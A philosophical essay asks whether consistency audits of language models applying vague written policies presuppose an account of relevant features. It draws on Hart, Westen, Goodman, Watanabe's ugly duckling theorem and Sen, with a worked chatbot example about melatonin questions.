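# Do consistency audits of vague rules presuppose an account of which features are relevant?

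## What a consistency audit of a vague rule does

A consistency audit compares how a system treats cases the auditor has judged alike, without using a list of correct verdicts. The system may be a court, a benefits office or a language model that applies a written policy. If it permits something in one case and forbids it in another, and the cases differ in no way that matters, the auditor can know that something has gone wrong without knowing which decision to correct. The method suits AI systems because their developers increasingly write down in ordinary language how the systems should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for instance, OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for its models' behaviour.

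The main objection to such audits comes from the philosophy of law. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart remarked that "treat like cases alike" remains an empty form until somebody settles which resemblances and differences matter. If he was right, the auditor may have to make that judgment, which the audit seemed to avoid.

### Open texture and the missing answer key

The obvious way to check a decision-maker is to compare its verdicts with the right ones. This is easy for a rule such as "no applicants under eighteen", but for many other rules there is no agreed list of right verdicts. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart 1958) gives the standard example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are harder to classify because each has some of a car's features and lacks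 others. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a decision because the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule applies.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture" for the way general terms have clear cases but leave some possible cases undecided. A borderline case is one that a rule's wording neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. Careful drafting reduces the number of borderline cases, but Hart thought it could never remove them all. Lawmakers do not foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided how to treat every combination. Those who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but they never thought of the electric toy car, so they never weighed quiet against the pleasure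 of the children who drive one.

Some critics dispute even Hart's clear core. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits the reply by the American jurist Lon Fuller, who imagined a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but Fuller doubted that the rule excludes it and held that nobody could tell without asking what the rule is for. Schauer explains that, on this view, language alone does not fix even the core.

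Borderline cases also occur in rules meant to be exact. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing language models, has an answer key. To check it, AI agents derived the answers from scratch using the published rules, twice for each of six scenarios. All twelve derivations matched the key under the default reading. But in two scenarios the rules did not specify whether an unreadable scan counts as a scan, and the only disagreements came from alternative readings of this sort.

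Rules about good conduct are much looser. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and had each judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. One evaluator flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, and the other two flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Each pair of evaluators agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one disputed case, a user had asked how a bank assesses loans, and the response gave a simplified example. One evaluator judged it compliant because it was educational. Another judged that it breached the section "Avoid regulated advice" because it had no disclaimer. The scenarios were designed to force conflicts between values, so the evaluators would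 probably disagree less about everyday requests.

But they also disagree about everyday requests. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five judge models apply 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's principles for its model Claude, to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%. These figures are higher than the typical rate of disagreement between two judges would be, because one dissenter among five is enough to count. Using human labels doesn't automatically solve the problem, since people who label responses under an underspecified principle must fill the gaps themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2026) says this gives them and the training process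 "substantial discretion" in how they rank a model's outputs.

Zhang and He and their colleagues compared several judges on the same case. A consistency audit compares one judge's verdicts on different cases. It can therefore go ahead even when judges disagree about the right verdict, provided the auditor can find cases that are alike.

### A running example

Suppose a company gives its chatbot the rule "do not give medical advice that calls for a clinician". This rule is invented, but similar rules exist. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. An earlier wording, in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, named legal and medical advice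 as examples. Those terms bind the people who use the tools, not the chatbot itself as the invented rule does.

Four questions reach the chatbot:

| Case | The question | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old | – |
| B | The same question, badly spelled | Looks alike |
| C | The same question, from someone who says she is a nurse | Disputed |
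| D | The same question, about a child who also takes a sedative | Looks different |

Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that answers A and refuses B. But not many people would complain if it answered A and sent the parent in D to a doctor, since a clinician should review the case when a second drug makes the child drowsy.

C is harder to judge. The child and the melatonin are the same, the chatbot cannot check that the speaker is a nurse, and the rule doesn't mention who is asking. But a nurse can make better use of the answer, and if the rule is meant to involve a clinician, perhaps one is already involved. The exact wording also matters. A nurse's licence looks more relevant under a clause like OpenAI's, which depends on the involvement of a licensed professional, than under the invented rule, though one could still argue about whether her asking the question counts as "appropriate involvement".

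### The parts of an audit

An audit of the chatbot needs pairs of like cases, a measure of how the chatbot treats each case, and a tolerance. It produces a single number, the inconsistency rate.

A like pair, such as A and B, is two cases that the auditor has judged to differ only in irrelevant ways. To get a few hundred more pairs, an auditor would typically collect real questions and rewrite each one, nowadays with the help of a language model. A careless rewrite of A might drop the child's age, and a difference in the chatbot's replies would then reflect a real difference between the questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) addresses this risk by using a second model to check whether 200 sampled outputs followed their instructions. The researchers then inspected 20 of that model's decisions by hand. They found no malformed outputs, and they disagreed with the model only where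 it had been too strict. Twenty is a small sample, and the check covers only whether a rewrite followed its instructions, so the auditor must still decide what to vary.

The measure of treatment determines what counts as deciding two cases the same way. The simplest measure has two values, "answered" and "refused", but actual replies vary more than that. The chatbot might name a dose, describe melatonin in general terms, or give the general description and add that the parent should call a paediatrician. Somebody has to sort these replies, and how well that works depends heavily on the categories. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that a model's source material covers only in part, a human and a model judge sorted 30 parts of answers and agreed on 28, a kappa of 0.89. The researcher then added a category for answers with an extra claim attached. On a fresh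 sample, agreement fell to 18 of 30, a kappa of 0.45, and after further instructions to the judge it recovered only to 0.52 or 0.61, depending on which model judged. With one human labeller and such small samples, the exact values mean little, but the drop is large enough to take seriously. If the sorting is unreliable, equivalent replies to A and B can end up in different categories, and the audit will report an inconsistency that isn't in the replies.

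An auditor also has to choose whether the reasons behind a verdict count as part of how a case is treated. *The Stability Trap* (2026) had language models repeatedly judge whether a text followed its instructions. Across 90 runs, the pass-or-fail verdicts were nearly identical, but the models' reasoning diverged considerably. An auditor who compares verdicts would call these judges very consistent, while one who thinks the reasons are part of the decision would not.

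With the pairs and the measure in place, the inconsistency rate d is the share of like pairs that get different verdicts. If n is the number of like pairs and k the number in which the verdicts differ, then

d = k / n.

A chatbot that splits 14 of 200 like pairs has d = 0.07. The tolerance is the highest d that the auditor will accept. If the tolerance is 0.05, this chatbot fails.

A tolerance of zero would usually be too strict, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Suppose a chatbot answers A and B with the same probability p, and the two replies are independent. The chance that it answers only one of them is then 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 when p = 0.9, even though spelling has no influence on what the chatbot does. So the auditor should also ask each question several times in identical words, using the system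 under audit, and see how far d exceeds the variation found there. *Transect* (2026), which describes software for reviewing long runs by AI agents, distinguishes repeated calls to one model, which give evidence of its stability, from votes among several models, which give evidence of their agreement, though neither figure is an error rate.

The value of d also depends on which pairs the auditor includes. Suppose an audit has 100 pairs of the A–B kind, of which the chatbot splits 4, and 100 pairs of the A–C kind, of which it splits 50. If the nurse's profession is irrelevant, all 200 are like pairs, d is 54/200 = 0.27, and the chatbot fails badly. If her profession is relevant, only the A–B spelling pairs belong in the set, d is 4/100 = 0.04, and the chatbot passes with the same replies.

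### Output audits and internal audits

The audit described so far is an output audit, which compares verdicts. An internal audit compares what happens inside the model as it reaches them. Written reasoning, which *The Stability Trap* examined, is still output because it is text the model produces. Internally, a language model turns a question into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of arithmetic until it arrives at a probability for each possible next word. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

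Nobody can interpret several thousand activations by eye, so researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a feature from a model's activations. To build one for the sedative in case D, a researcher would ask the model several hundred questions, half of them mentioning a second drug, and record the activations at some layer. The researcher would then fit a formula, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, that separates the two halves, and test it on new questions. If it also separates those, the activations carry information about the second drug.

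An internal audit can find that the chatbot reached the same verdict in different ways, even when an output audit finds no difference. The chatbot might refuse both A and B, but a probe might show that the bad spelling in B led it to represent the writer as a child.

Some internal signals are closer to a model's output. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probabilities that a judging model assigns to "yes" and "no" when it gives its verdict, which show whether the model was nearly certain or close to undecided. The researchers still had to decide what counts as a "no". In one model's vocabulary, 765 distinct word-pieces match under a naive rule, including "November". They compared the naive rule with exact matching, and the choice made almost no difference to their results. But it was still a judgment of sameness, and they made it before they had anything to compare.

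### Some judgment of relevance, or a settled account of it

A relevance criterion determines which differences between cases may change the verdict under a rule. The objection to consistency audits is that they presuppose such a criterion. This claim has two possible readings, one much stronger than the other.

The claim that audits presuppose an account of relevant features can mean that an audit needs *some judgment of relevance*. To count A and B as a like pair, the auditor has to judge that spelling should not change the verdict. This is an irrelevance judgment about one particular difference, and it doesn't settle whether the nurse or the sedative is relevant.

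Or it can mean that an audit needs *a settled account of relevance*, a criterion complete enough to determine whether any two cases are alike for the rule's purposes. Hart described something close to one when he imagined a judge who treats three features as always necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle: normal use on land, the capacity to carry a person, and self-propulsion. By these criteria, the electric toy car is a vehicle, the bicycle and the aeroplane are not, and colour is irrelevant. Hart thought this a poor way to apply the rule because it ignores the social consequences, so an account can be settled without being good. A good settled account would be much harder to write.

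Anyone with a settled account of relevance has made some judgments of relevance, but someone can make such judgments without having a settled account. The value of the audit depends on which of the two it requires. If some judgment of relevance is enough, an auditor can test the chatbot by varying spelling without taking a side in the dispute about the nurse, and people who audit real AI systems by varying such details are justified in doing so. If a settled account is required, the auditor must resolve the nurse's case, and every other case like it, before comparing anything. That auditor would be close to having an answer key, because a settled account sorts all possible cases into groups of like cases, and one correct verdict in each group would then determine the rest.

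The dispute is therefore about whether an auditor can judge a feature irrelevant without an account of which features are relevant. Spelling seems easy to judge irrelevant. A defender of the objection can answer that it is easy only for someone who already knows what a rule about medical advice is for, and that this knowledge is a larger part of an account of relevance than the auditor admits.

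## The objection that "treat like cases alike" is empty

The suspicion that nobody can judge even spelling irrelevant without a larger account of relevance goes back to Hart's argument about justice in *Justice and Morality*, chapter VIII of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart took the leading precept of justice to be "Treat like cases alike", to which he added "and treat different cases differently". He thought the precept was central but incomplete. Any set of people will resemble one another in some respects and differ in others, so a judge who knows only the precept cannot tell which people count as like cases. Until somebody establishes which resemblances and differences are relevant, the precept "must remain an empty form".

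Hart's example is the law against homicide. It would be unjust for courts to treat red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, and just as unjust to treat sane and insane offenders alike. Hair colour and sanity are both real differences between offenders. A judge has to ignore hair colour and act on sanity, but nobody could work that out from "treat like cases alike" alone.

Hart concluded that the idea of justice combines a constant precept, "treat like cases alike", with a varying criterion for deciding when cases are alike for a given purpose. He compared it with words such as "tall" and "warm". A tall child may be the same height as a short man, because people judge children and men by different standards. Justice is more complicated, he thought, because people can dispute the criterion even when they agree on what they are judging. Someone who believed that some people were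 naturally fitted to be slaves, a view Hart found traces of in Aristotle and Plato, could accept the precept and still deny slaves what free people receive, while an opponent of slavery accepts the precept but rejects that criterion.

The argument shows that the precept needs a supplement, but not how complete the supplement must be. Someone who condemns a law for punishing red-haired murderers more severely has judged that hair colour is irrelevant, but she need not have decided whether drunkenness or provocation is relevant. Hart wrote that to fill the form we must know "what differences are relevant", which could mean all the relevant differences or only those at stake in the comparison. On the narrower reading, he was asking for some judgment of relevance, not a settled account. He also thought that officials who apply an existing law can take the relevant differences from the law itself,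 so he saw most room for dispute where people criticise the law rather than its application.

### Westen's dilemma

Peter Westen, an American law professor, thought that the supplement would make the precept pointless. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), he argued that the principle of treating likes alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. In his view, the principle is meaningless without outside values to determine which people and which treatments are alike, and superfluous once we have those values.

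Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, restated the argument that the principle is empty before attacking it. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, because no two people are. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if that were enough, the principle would require the same treatment for everybody. Since both readings are absurd, "alike" must mean alike in a respect that matters morally. But people cannot observe moral likeness as they observe height. When they call two people alike in this sense, they have already adopted a standard that prescribes a certain treatment for people with a certain feature.

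According to the rest of the dilemma, someone who has the standard no longer needs to compare cases. Suppose a rule grants a heating allowance to every pensioner whose income falls below a fixed sum. Two pensioners below that sum are alike for the rule's purposes, but each should receive the allowance because the rule grants it to her, not because the other pensioner receives it. An official who applies the rule correctly to each of them has already treated them alike. Westen therefore held that statements about equality reduce to simpler statements about rights. He also thought that reasoning in terms of equality confuses people, and he wanted lawyers and moralists to stop using the idea to explain anything.

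*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, gives an example that supports Westen. Suppose the right principle is that people's votes should be weighted by their rationality. The principle requires equal votes if people are equally rational and unequal votes otherwise. Equality is a by-product of applying a principle that doesn't mention it. Waldron also describes a country where the police break up black citizens' demonstrations and leave white citizens' demonstrations alone. The black demonstrators could complain of unequal treatment, but they would hardly be satisfied if the police began to break up everyone's demonstrations, because they want the police to respect their right to demonstrate.

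Westen's argument applies to treatments as well as to people. Waldron explains that whether two things are equal depends on the standard of measurement and the margin of error, both of which people choose with a purpose in mind. Objects of 15.71 and 16.01 ounces both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale, but a laboratory balance distinguishes them. An auditor makes this kind of choice when she sorts the chatbot's replies into categories, so she needs a standard for which replies are alike as well as one for which questions are alike.

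The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen had made a narrower version of the argument, about equality before the law, decades before Westen. Thomsen's *Concept, Principle, and Norm* quotes Kelsen's claim that such equality means only that courts shall make no distinction that the law itself does not make. Kelsen thought this had hardly anything to do with equality. He took it to be the principle of legality, which requires officials to apply the law as it is meant, whether the law is just or unjust. Westen extended the criticism to equality in morals and law generally.

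Westen's dilemma contains two charges. The first is that the principle is empty, because nobody can use it without a criterion of relevance from elsewhere. The second is that it is redundant, because it adds nothing for someone who has that criterion. Hart made only the first charge. If emptiness also applies to audits, the auditor needs a relevance criterion before she can count any inconsistencies. If redundancy applies as well, the audit is a waste of time even for an auditor who has the criterion, since she could apply it to each case separately and learn everything the comparison would show.

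### The replies of 1982 and 1983

Burton replied that Westen's method would make rules and rights empty too. He imagined one state law against hanging the governor in effigy and another against hanging any person, including the governor. Burton thought both cases easy under the First Amendment to the American constitution, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, since hanging an effigy is protected expression and hanging a governor is not. But nobody can deduce this from the word "speech", because both acts express a political opinion in some respect and both harm the governor's interests. Burton argued that people get the answer by analogy, seeing that hanging the effigy is more like giving a lecture against the governor's policies and hanging the governor is more like killing one's spouse.

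Further rules about how to apply the rule do not remove the need for analogies. American courts sometimes ask whether a law is necessary to protect a "compelling state interest". Burton pointed out that this amounts to saying that free expression is more important than a state law unless the state law is more important. A court would need another rule to determine which interests are compelling, and then a further rule for applying that rule. He concluded that if equality is empty because it depends on values outside itself, then rules are empty too, and lawyers would have nothing left to reason with. He preferred to keep both equality and rules and to reject the method of analysis.

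In a footnote that Burton quotes, Westen allowed that some purely formal concepts, such as rights, are handy and even indispensable. He could therefore answer that rules are empty but useful, whereas talk of equality does more harm than good. Burton replied that Westen had offered no empirical grounds for thinking that equality causes more confusion than rules do.

For vague rules, Burton's argument weakens the charge of redundancy. That charge assumes that somebody can apply the rule to each case separately, so that comparing cases adds nothing. This is easy with the heating allowance but often not with "freedom of speech", because people work out what that rule requires partly by comparing cases. But Burton's argument does not help against the charge of emptiness. He accepted that choosing the important respects is a normative judgment and that finding grounds for it "is no small problem".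 If he is right that the words of a rule do not settle which respects are important, the auditor's position is harder, because she cannot simply take her criterion from the rule.

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, argued that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality by itself is insufficient, and that an insufficient principle can still have meaning. He added that equality is necessary, because no other concept shows that different treatment matters. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, maintained in reply that equality is empty by its very meaning and has no normative content of its own. He illustrated this with "all men are created equal" from the Declaration of Independence.

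Chemerinsky is right that a principle can be insufficient without being meaningless, but Hart could have agreed, since he called the precept both central and incomplete. The claim that different treatment matters is more useful to an auditor. If she finds that the chatbot answers the nurse in case C and refuses the parent in case A, she can ask the company for a reason before she has one of her own. But the company may reply that the speaker in C is a nurse, and the auditor must then judge whether that is a good reason. She also cannot demand a reason for every difference in treatment. The chatbot answers questions about baking bread and refuses some questions about sedatives, and nobody asks the company to explain this because everyone already sees a relevant difference. Asking for reasons therefore shifts the burden of proof onto the company, but the auditor still needs a criterion for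 which differences are relevant.

The law professor Anthony D'Amato gave a third reply in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* (1983). He agreed that Westen had cleared away much confused rhetoric about equal protection. But Westen claimed that equality has no substantive content at all, and a single counterexample would refute that claim. D'Amato offered a hypothetical case he had used when teaching constitutional law, and argued that if it worked there would be others. A successful counterexample would have to involve someone who received at least what she was due, considered on her own, and who still had a justified complaint because of how someone else fared.

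### Comparative and noncomparative complaints

Describing such a case requires the distinction between comparative and noncomparative injustice, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced in a 1974 article. According to Simons (2016), in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice*, whether someone has suffered an injustice depends on how others fared or would have fared on a comparative conception, but not on a noncomparative one.

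Simons illustrates this with a judge who may choose any sentence between five and ten years. Two offenders played the same part in a crime in all relevant respects, but the judge gives one five years and the other ten. Because both sentences are within the judge's discretion, the offender who got ten years can complain only about the difference. The judge could correct the injustice by giving both offenders five years, ten years, or the same sentence in between. If the law instead entitled an offender to five years and the judge imposed seven, the sentence would be wrong whatever anyone else received, and only reducing it to five years would correct it.

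Westen could describe the first offender's complaint without mentioning equality, by saying that she has a right not to receive a longer sentence than someone who played the same part. Chemerinsky thought that Westen's whole treatment of equality worked this way and merely hid the concept under a different label. The label makes no difference to an audit, because an auditor would have to compare the two sentences to find the violation under either description.

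Not everyone accepts that a purely comparative complaint has moral force. *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert* (2013) describes a case in which God sends Adam to burn in Hell, as he deserves, and largely spares Eve, whose record is identical. Adam has received no more than he deserved, so it is unclear why Eve's good fortune should give him grounds for complaint. The article makes the best case for Adam's complaint but does not endorse it as such.

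The same doubt divides the lawyers who took up Westen's argument. Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, describes a parent with two children who are equally entitled to dessert. The parent gives Emily some chocolate cake and then decides this was a mistake. Andy now asks for his. Giving him cake might prevent a quarrel, but Peters asks whether the fact that Emily got some is in itself a reason to give Andy some, even if neither child could ever find out what the other had received. He suspects many people would say yes, but he disagrees. He thinks any good reason for equal treatment here must come from its consequences.

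Kent Greenawalt, another of Westen's critics, was more sympathetic to Andy. Peters reports that Greenawalt thought people feel wronged when an equal does better, apart from any other disadvantage, and that good decision-makers should give this feeling some weight. Westen had earlier rejected a principle of this kind in a reply to Greenawalt, calling it untrue because it would tell people to do what they know they should not do. Thomsen answers that this follows only if the principle gives a decisive reason. The parent could treat Emily's cake as one reason to give Andy some and still refuse because the cake is bad for his teeth.

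Thomsen seems right about this, but the point does not answer the objection that an audit is empty. Emily's cake is a reason to give Andy some only if the children are in the same position, and somebody has to judge that they are. An audit also does not depend on settling the moral dispute, because an auditor can look for inconsistencies as signs of error, whether or not they are unjust in themselves.

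Thomsen also defines two cases as alike if the same set of actions is permissible in both, a definition that bears directly on vague rules. The set may contain more than one action, as it does for Simons's judge. Suppose the rule about medical advice allows the chatbot either to describe melatonin in general terms or to refer the parent to a doctor. If the chatbot gives the description in A and the referral in B, which is the same question badly spelled, both replies are permissible. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Only someone who compared them would notice that the spelling had changed the outcome. The comparison is therefore not redundant, even for a reviewer who knows exactly what the rule permits.

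Another difficulty is that if cases are alike because the same verdicts are permissible in both, the auditor apparently has to know which verdicts are permissible before she can choose her pairs, and then she already has an answer key. She could reply that she needs to know only that the permissible verdicts are the same, not what they are. Someone can know that two copies of an exam have the same correct answers without being able to answer any of the questions. Whether an auditor can know this about two differently worded questions depends on what it takes to judge a difference irrelevant.

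### The objection in premises

Applied to consistency audits, the objection at its strongest runs as follows.

1. An audit reveals an inconsistency only if the cases it compares are alike for the rule's purposes.
2. Any two cases resemble each other in some respects and differ in others, so it takes a relevance criterion to determine whether they are alike for the rule's purposes.
3. A vague rule does not supply that criterion, and neither does anything else, so the auditor has to.
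4. An auditor cannot judge even one difference irrelevant without a settled account of relevance.
5. The auditor must have that account before she compares any cases.

Therefore, a consistency audit of a vague rule presupposes the auditor's own settled account of relevance.

Premise 1 follows from what a consistency audit is. Premise 2 is Hart's argument, and formal results about similarity also support it. But Hart's argument establishes only premise 2, which together with premise 1 shows that an audit needs some judgment of relevance. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to get from there to a settled account. Hart's own examples fit premise 4 rather badly. He called height, weight and beauty "obvious irrelevancies" in the distribution of legal burdens and benefits without first saying which features are relevant to every such distribution. A defender of premise 4 would say that he was relying on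 an account of what law is for and didn't need to spell it out.

The replies to the objection attack it at different points:

| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| The rule or its purpose settles which differences are relevant | 3 |
| The model's internals can supply the criterion | 3 |
| An auditor needs only differences that everyone agrees are irrelevant | 4 |
| An auditor can settle relevance case by case | 5 |

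Cases A and C show how strong the objection is where people disagree about relevance. Suppose the chatbot refuses the parent and answers the nurse. A critic can say that it has treated like cases differently, and the company can reply that the cases are not alike. Both are appealing to Hart's precept, which favours neither. An auditor sides with the critic if she includes A and C among her like pairs, and with the company if she leaves them out because a nurse's training matters. If she leaves them out because she is unsure, she will learn nothing about whether the chatbot handles professional claims consistently.

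Now suppose she decides that the nurse's profession is irrelevant. From this criterion, she can infer only that the chatbot should give A and C the same verdict. In the imaginary audit described earlier, it gave different verdicts in 50 of 100 such pairs, which she could not have learned by thinking about the rule. The comparison therefore adds information, and Westen's charge of redundancy does not apply to audits. She would still not know whether the chatbot should have answered both questions or refused both. If the rule permits either, the company could make the chatbot consistent in either direction, as Simons's judge could with the two sentences. If the rule forbids answering, the chatbot must refuse both.

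Westen's charge concerns what justifies a decision. If a rule entitles two pensioners to an allowance, comparing them adds nothing to the entitlement of either. An auditor uses the same principle differently, comparing cases to find mistakes. If two clocks in a room show different times, a visitor can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the time. But she does have to know that both are meant to show local time, since one of the clocks in a hotel lobby may be set to Tokyo.

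## Why similarity alone cannot say which cases are alike

An auditor who wants to avoid deciding which features matter could measure the overall similarity between cases and treat the closest pairs as alike. A computer can score thousands of questions this way without anyone deciding whether the detail about the nurse matters. If this worked, premise 3 of the objection would be false, because similarity would supply the relevance criterion.

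Even simple measures of similarity can misjudge which cases are alike. Suppose A reads "Is melatonin safe for my ten-year-old?" and B reads "is melatonnin saif for my ten-yearold". D repeats A's wording and adds "who takes a sedative". A common similarity score divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words that appear in either. Ignoring capitals, A and D share six words out of ten and score 0.6, while A and B share three out of nine and score 0.33. An auditor who trusted these scores would accept the question about the sedative as a like case and reject the misspelled one. She could correct the spelling before scoring, but only because she has already judged spelling irrelevant.

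A measure that took in every feature, and not only words, would still need an account of which features are relevant, because a theorem about similarity shows that such a measure could not rank any pair of cases above any other.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe published the theorem in 1969. Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that Watanabe named it after Hans Christian Andersen's story because the theorem seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

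We can prove a small version with the four questions to the chatbot. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a case, such as "mentions a second drug". We treat predicates that apply to exactly the same cases as one, to avoid counting the same similarity twice. Each predicate then applies to some, all or none of A, B, C and D. It either applies or doesn't apply to each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates.

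A predicate that A and B share must include both of them, but it may include or leave out C, and it may include or leave out D. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 shared predicates. The same reasoning applies to A and D, or to any other pair. In words, the shared predicates could be these:

| Predicates that apply to A and B | Predicates that apply to A and D |
|---|---|
| Mentions no profession and no second drug (A, B) | Mentions no profession and has correct spelling (A, D) |
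| Mentions no second drug (A, B, C) | Has correct spelling (A, C, D) |
| Mentions no profession (A, B, D) | Mentions no profession (A, B, D) |
| Asks about melatonin for a ten-year-old (all four) | Asks about melatonin for a ten-year-old (all four) |

Counting differences as well does not break the tie. Four predicates apply to A but not B, four to B but not A, and four to neither. If similarity is the number of predicates two cases share divided by the number that apply to at least one of them, every pair scores 4/12, or one third. Any other formula that uses only these counts also gives every pair the same score. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because with n cases there are 2ⁿ predicates and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

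Watanabe's own version starts with ordinary predicates and combines them using "and", "or" and "not". For example, three features of a question might be whether it is spelled correctly, whether it mentions a profession, and whether it mentions a second drug. These features allow eight combinations, and each set of combinations defines a predicate, so there are 2⁸ = 256 predicates. Any two questions that differ in at least one of the three features share 2⁶ = 64 of them. B, which differs from A only in spelling, therefore shares as many predicates with A as does a misspelled question from a nurse about a child on a sedative, which differs from A in all three features.

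Hardly anyone can believe that these two questions are equally similar to A. Blumson agrees and looks for an assumption to give up. The theorem assumes that every combination of predicates is itself a predicate, including odd ones such as "is misspelled or mentions a sedative". It also assumes that all predicates have the same weight, so similarity depends only on how many predicates two cases share and how many they don't. Blumson argues that having infinitely many predicates does not cause the problem, since the same result follows when the number is finite.

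The easiest assumption to drop is that every combination counts. If the auditor counts only the three basic features, the misspelled question from the nurse shares none of them with A, while B shares two, so the measure can now rank some pairs. But A also shares two features with C and two with D, so the three comparisons that interest her are tied. She can break the tie by changing the list, but the ranking then depends on which feature she divides. If she replaces "spelling" with separate entries for spelling, punctuation and capitals, all of which are wrong in B, A shares two of five features with B and four of five with D. If she instead divides "mentions a second drug" into three entries, B is closer to A than D is.

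### Weights and respects

She could keep all sixteen predicates and give the important ones more weight. Blumson points out that this method includes the previous one, because leaving a predicate off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose the similarity of two cases is the total weight w of the predicates they share. The last two rows of the table are the same for both pairs, so they cancel out, and A is more similar to B than to D exactly when

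w(no profession and no second drug) + w(no second drug) > w(no profession and correct spelling) + w(correct spelling).

An auditor who gives more weight to second drugs than to spelling will get the ranking that most people expect. But that weighting relies on her own judgment that second drugs matter more under the rule, and she had hoped to avoid making such judgments by using the measure. A distance between a model's activations also contains weights, although training sets them. Fairness researchers who want algorithms to treat similar people similarly also need a source for their measure of similarity.

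The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, considered weighting properties by importance but thought that importance varied too much with context and interest to support fixed distinctions. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. Judging by sight, most people would call the two colourless liquids more alike, but a thirsty person who knew what the glasses contained would group the two glasses of water together.

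According to Goodman, saying that two things are similar is incomplete until somebody says in what respect, just as saying that something is "to the left" is incomplete until somebody says of what. But he thought "similar" was worse than "to the left", because a speaker can drop it once she has named the respect. For example, "A and B are similar in mentioning no second drug" means only that neither mentions one. This resembles Westen's charge of redundancy, and an auditor can give the same answer, that she still has to compare the chatbot's replies.

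Goodman also argues that two runs of an experiment always differ in some ways, so a scientist needs at least a partial theory of what is under test to say whether the second run repeats the first. The word "partial" matters for the dispute about audits. Chemists who repeat a measurement on a different weekday assume that the weekday makes no difference, but they do not need a complete theory of what does.

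### Sen and the last apple

Economists have a similar problem with consistent choice. Many of their theories require a person's choices to meet certain conditions, whatever she is trying to achieve. One of these, called condition α, requires that if she picks an option from a large menu, she also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Amartya Sen had formulated this condition himself, but in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) he argued that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

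Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his main example. A woman at a dinner table can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or take nothing (x). She takes nothing. If there had been a second apple (z), she would have taken y. Writing C for what she chooses from a menu, her choices are

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

This breaks condition α, because she picks y from the larger menu and rejects it when only x and y remain. Her behaviour makes sense, though, because she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. An observer who saw only the labels x and y could not tell whether she was being polite or choosing erratically.

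In Sen's second example, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. He would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option would have changed his opinion of the host. Similarly, a chatbot might answer question A at the start of a conversation but refuse the same question, word for word, after the user has asked how much melatonin would knock a child out, because the earlier message is evidence of what the user intends. So even identically worded questions may not be like cases, and an auditor who ignores the earlier messages has judged them irrelevant.

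Bossert and Suzumura accept Sen's criticism and show how much of the theory of consistent choice still holds. They describe a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each consisting of a menu and an option that may not be chosen from it. For the two baskets, the list has one entry, which forbids taking y from {x, y}. They then require a chosen option to be at least as good as every other permitted option, rather than every option on the menu. The woman was permitted only to take nothing from the first basket, so her choice there is not evidence that she prefers nothing to an apple, and the apparent inconsistency disappears.

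The revised theory can still identify inconsistent choices. Suppose the woman takes one apple from a basket of two but none from a basket of three. The norm against taking the last apple permits her to take one in both cases. By taking none from the larger basket, she ranks taking no apple at least as high as taking any of the three, so she should also have been willing to take none from the smaller basket. An observer who knows the norm can find this inconsistency without knowing how much she likes apples.

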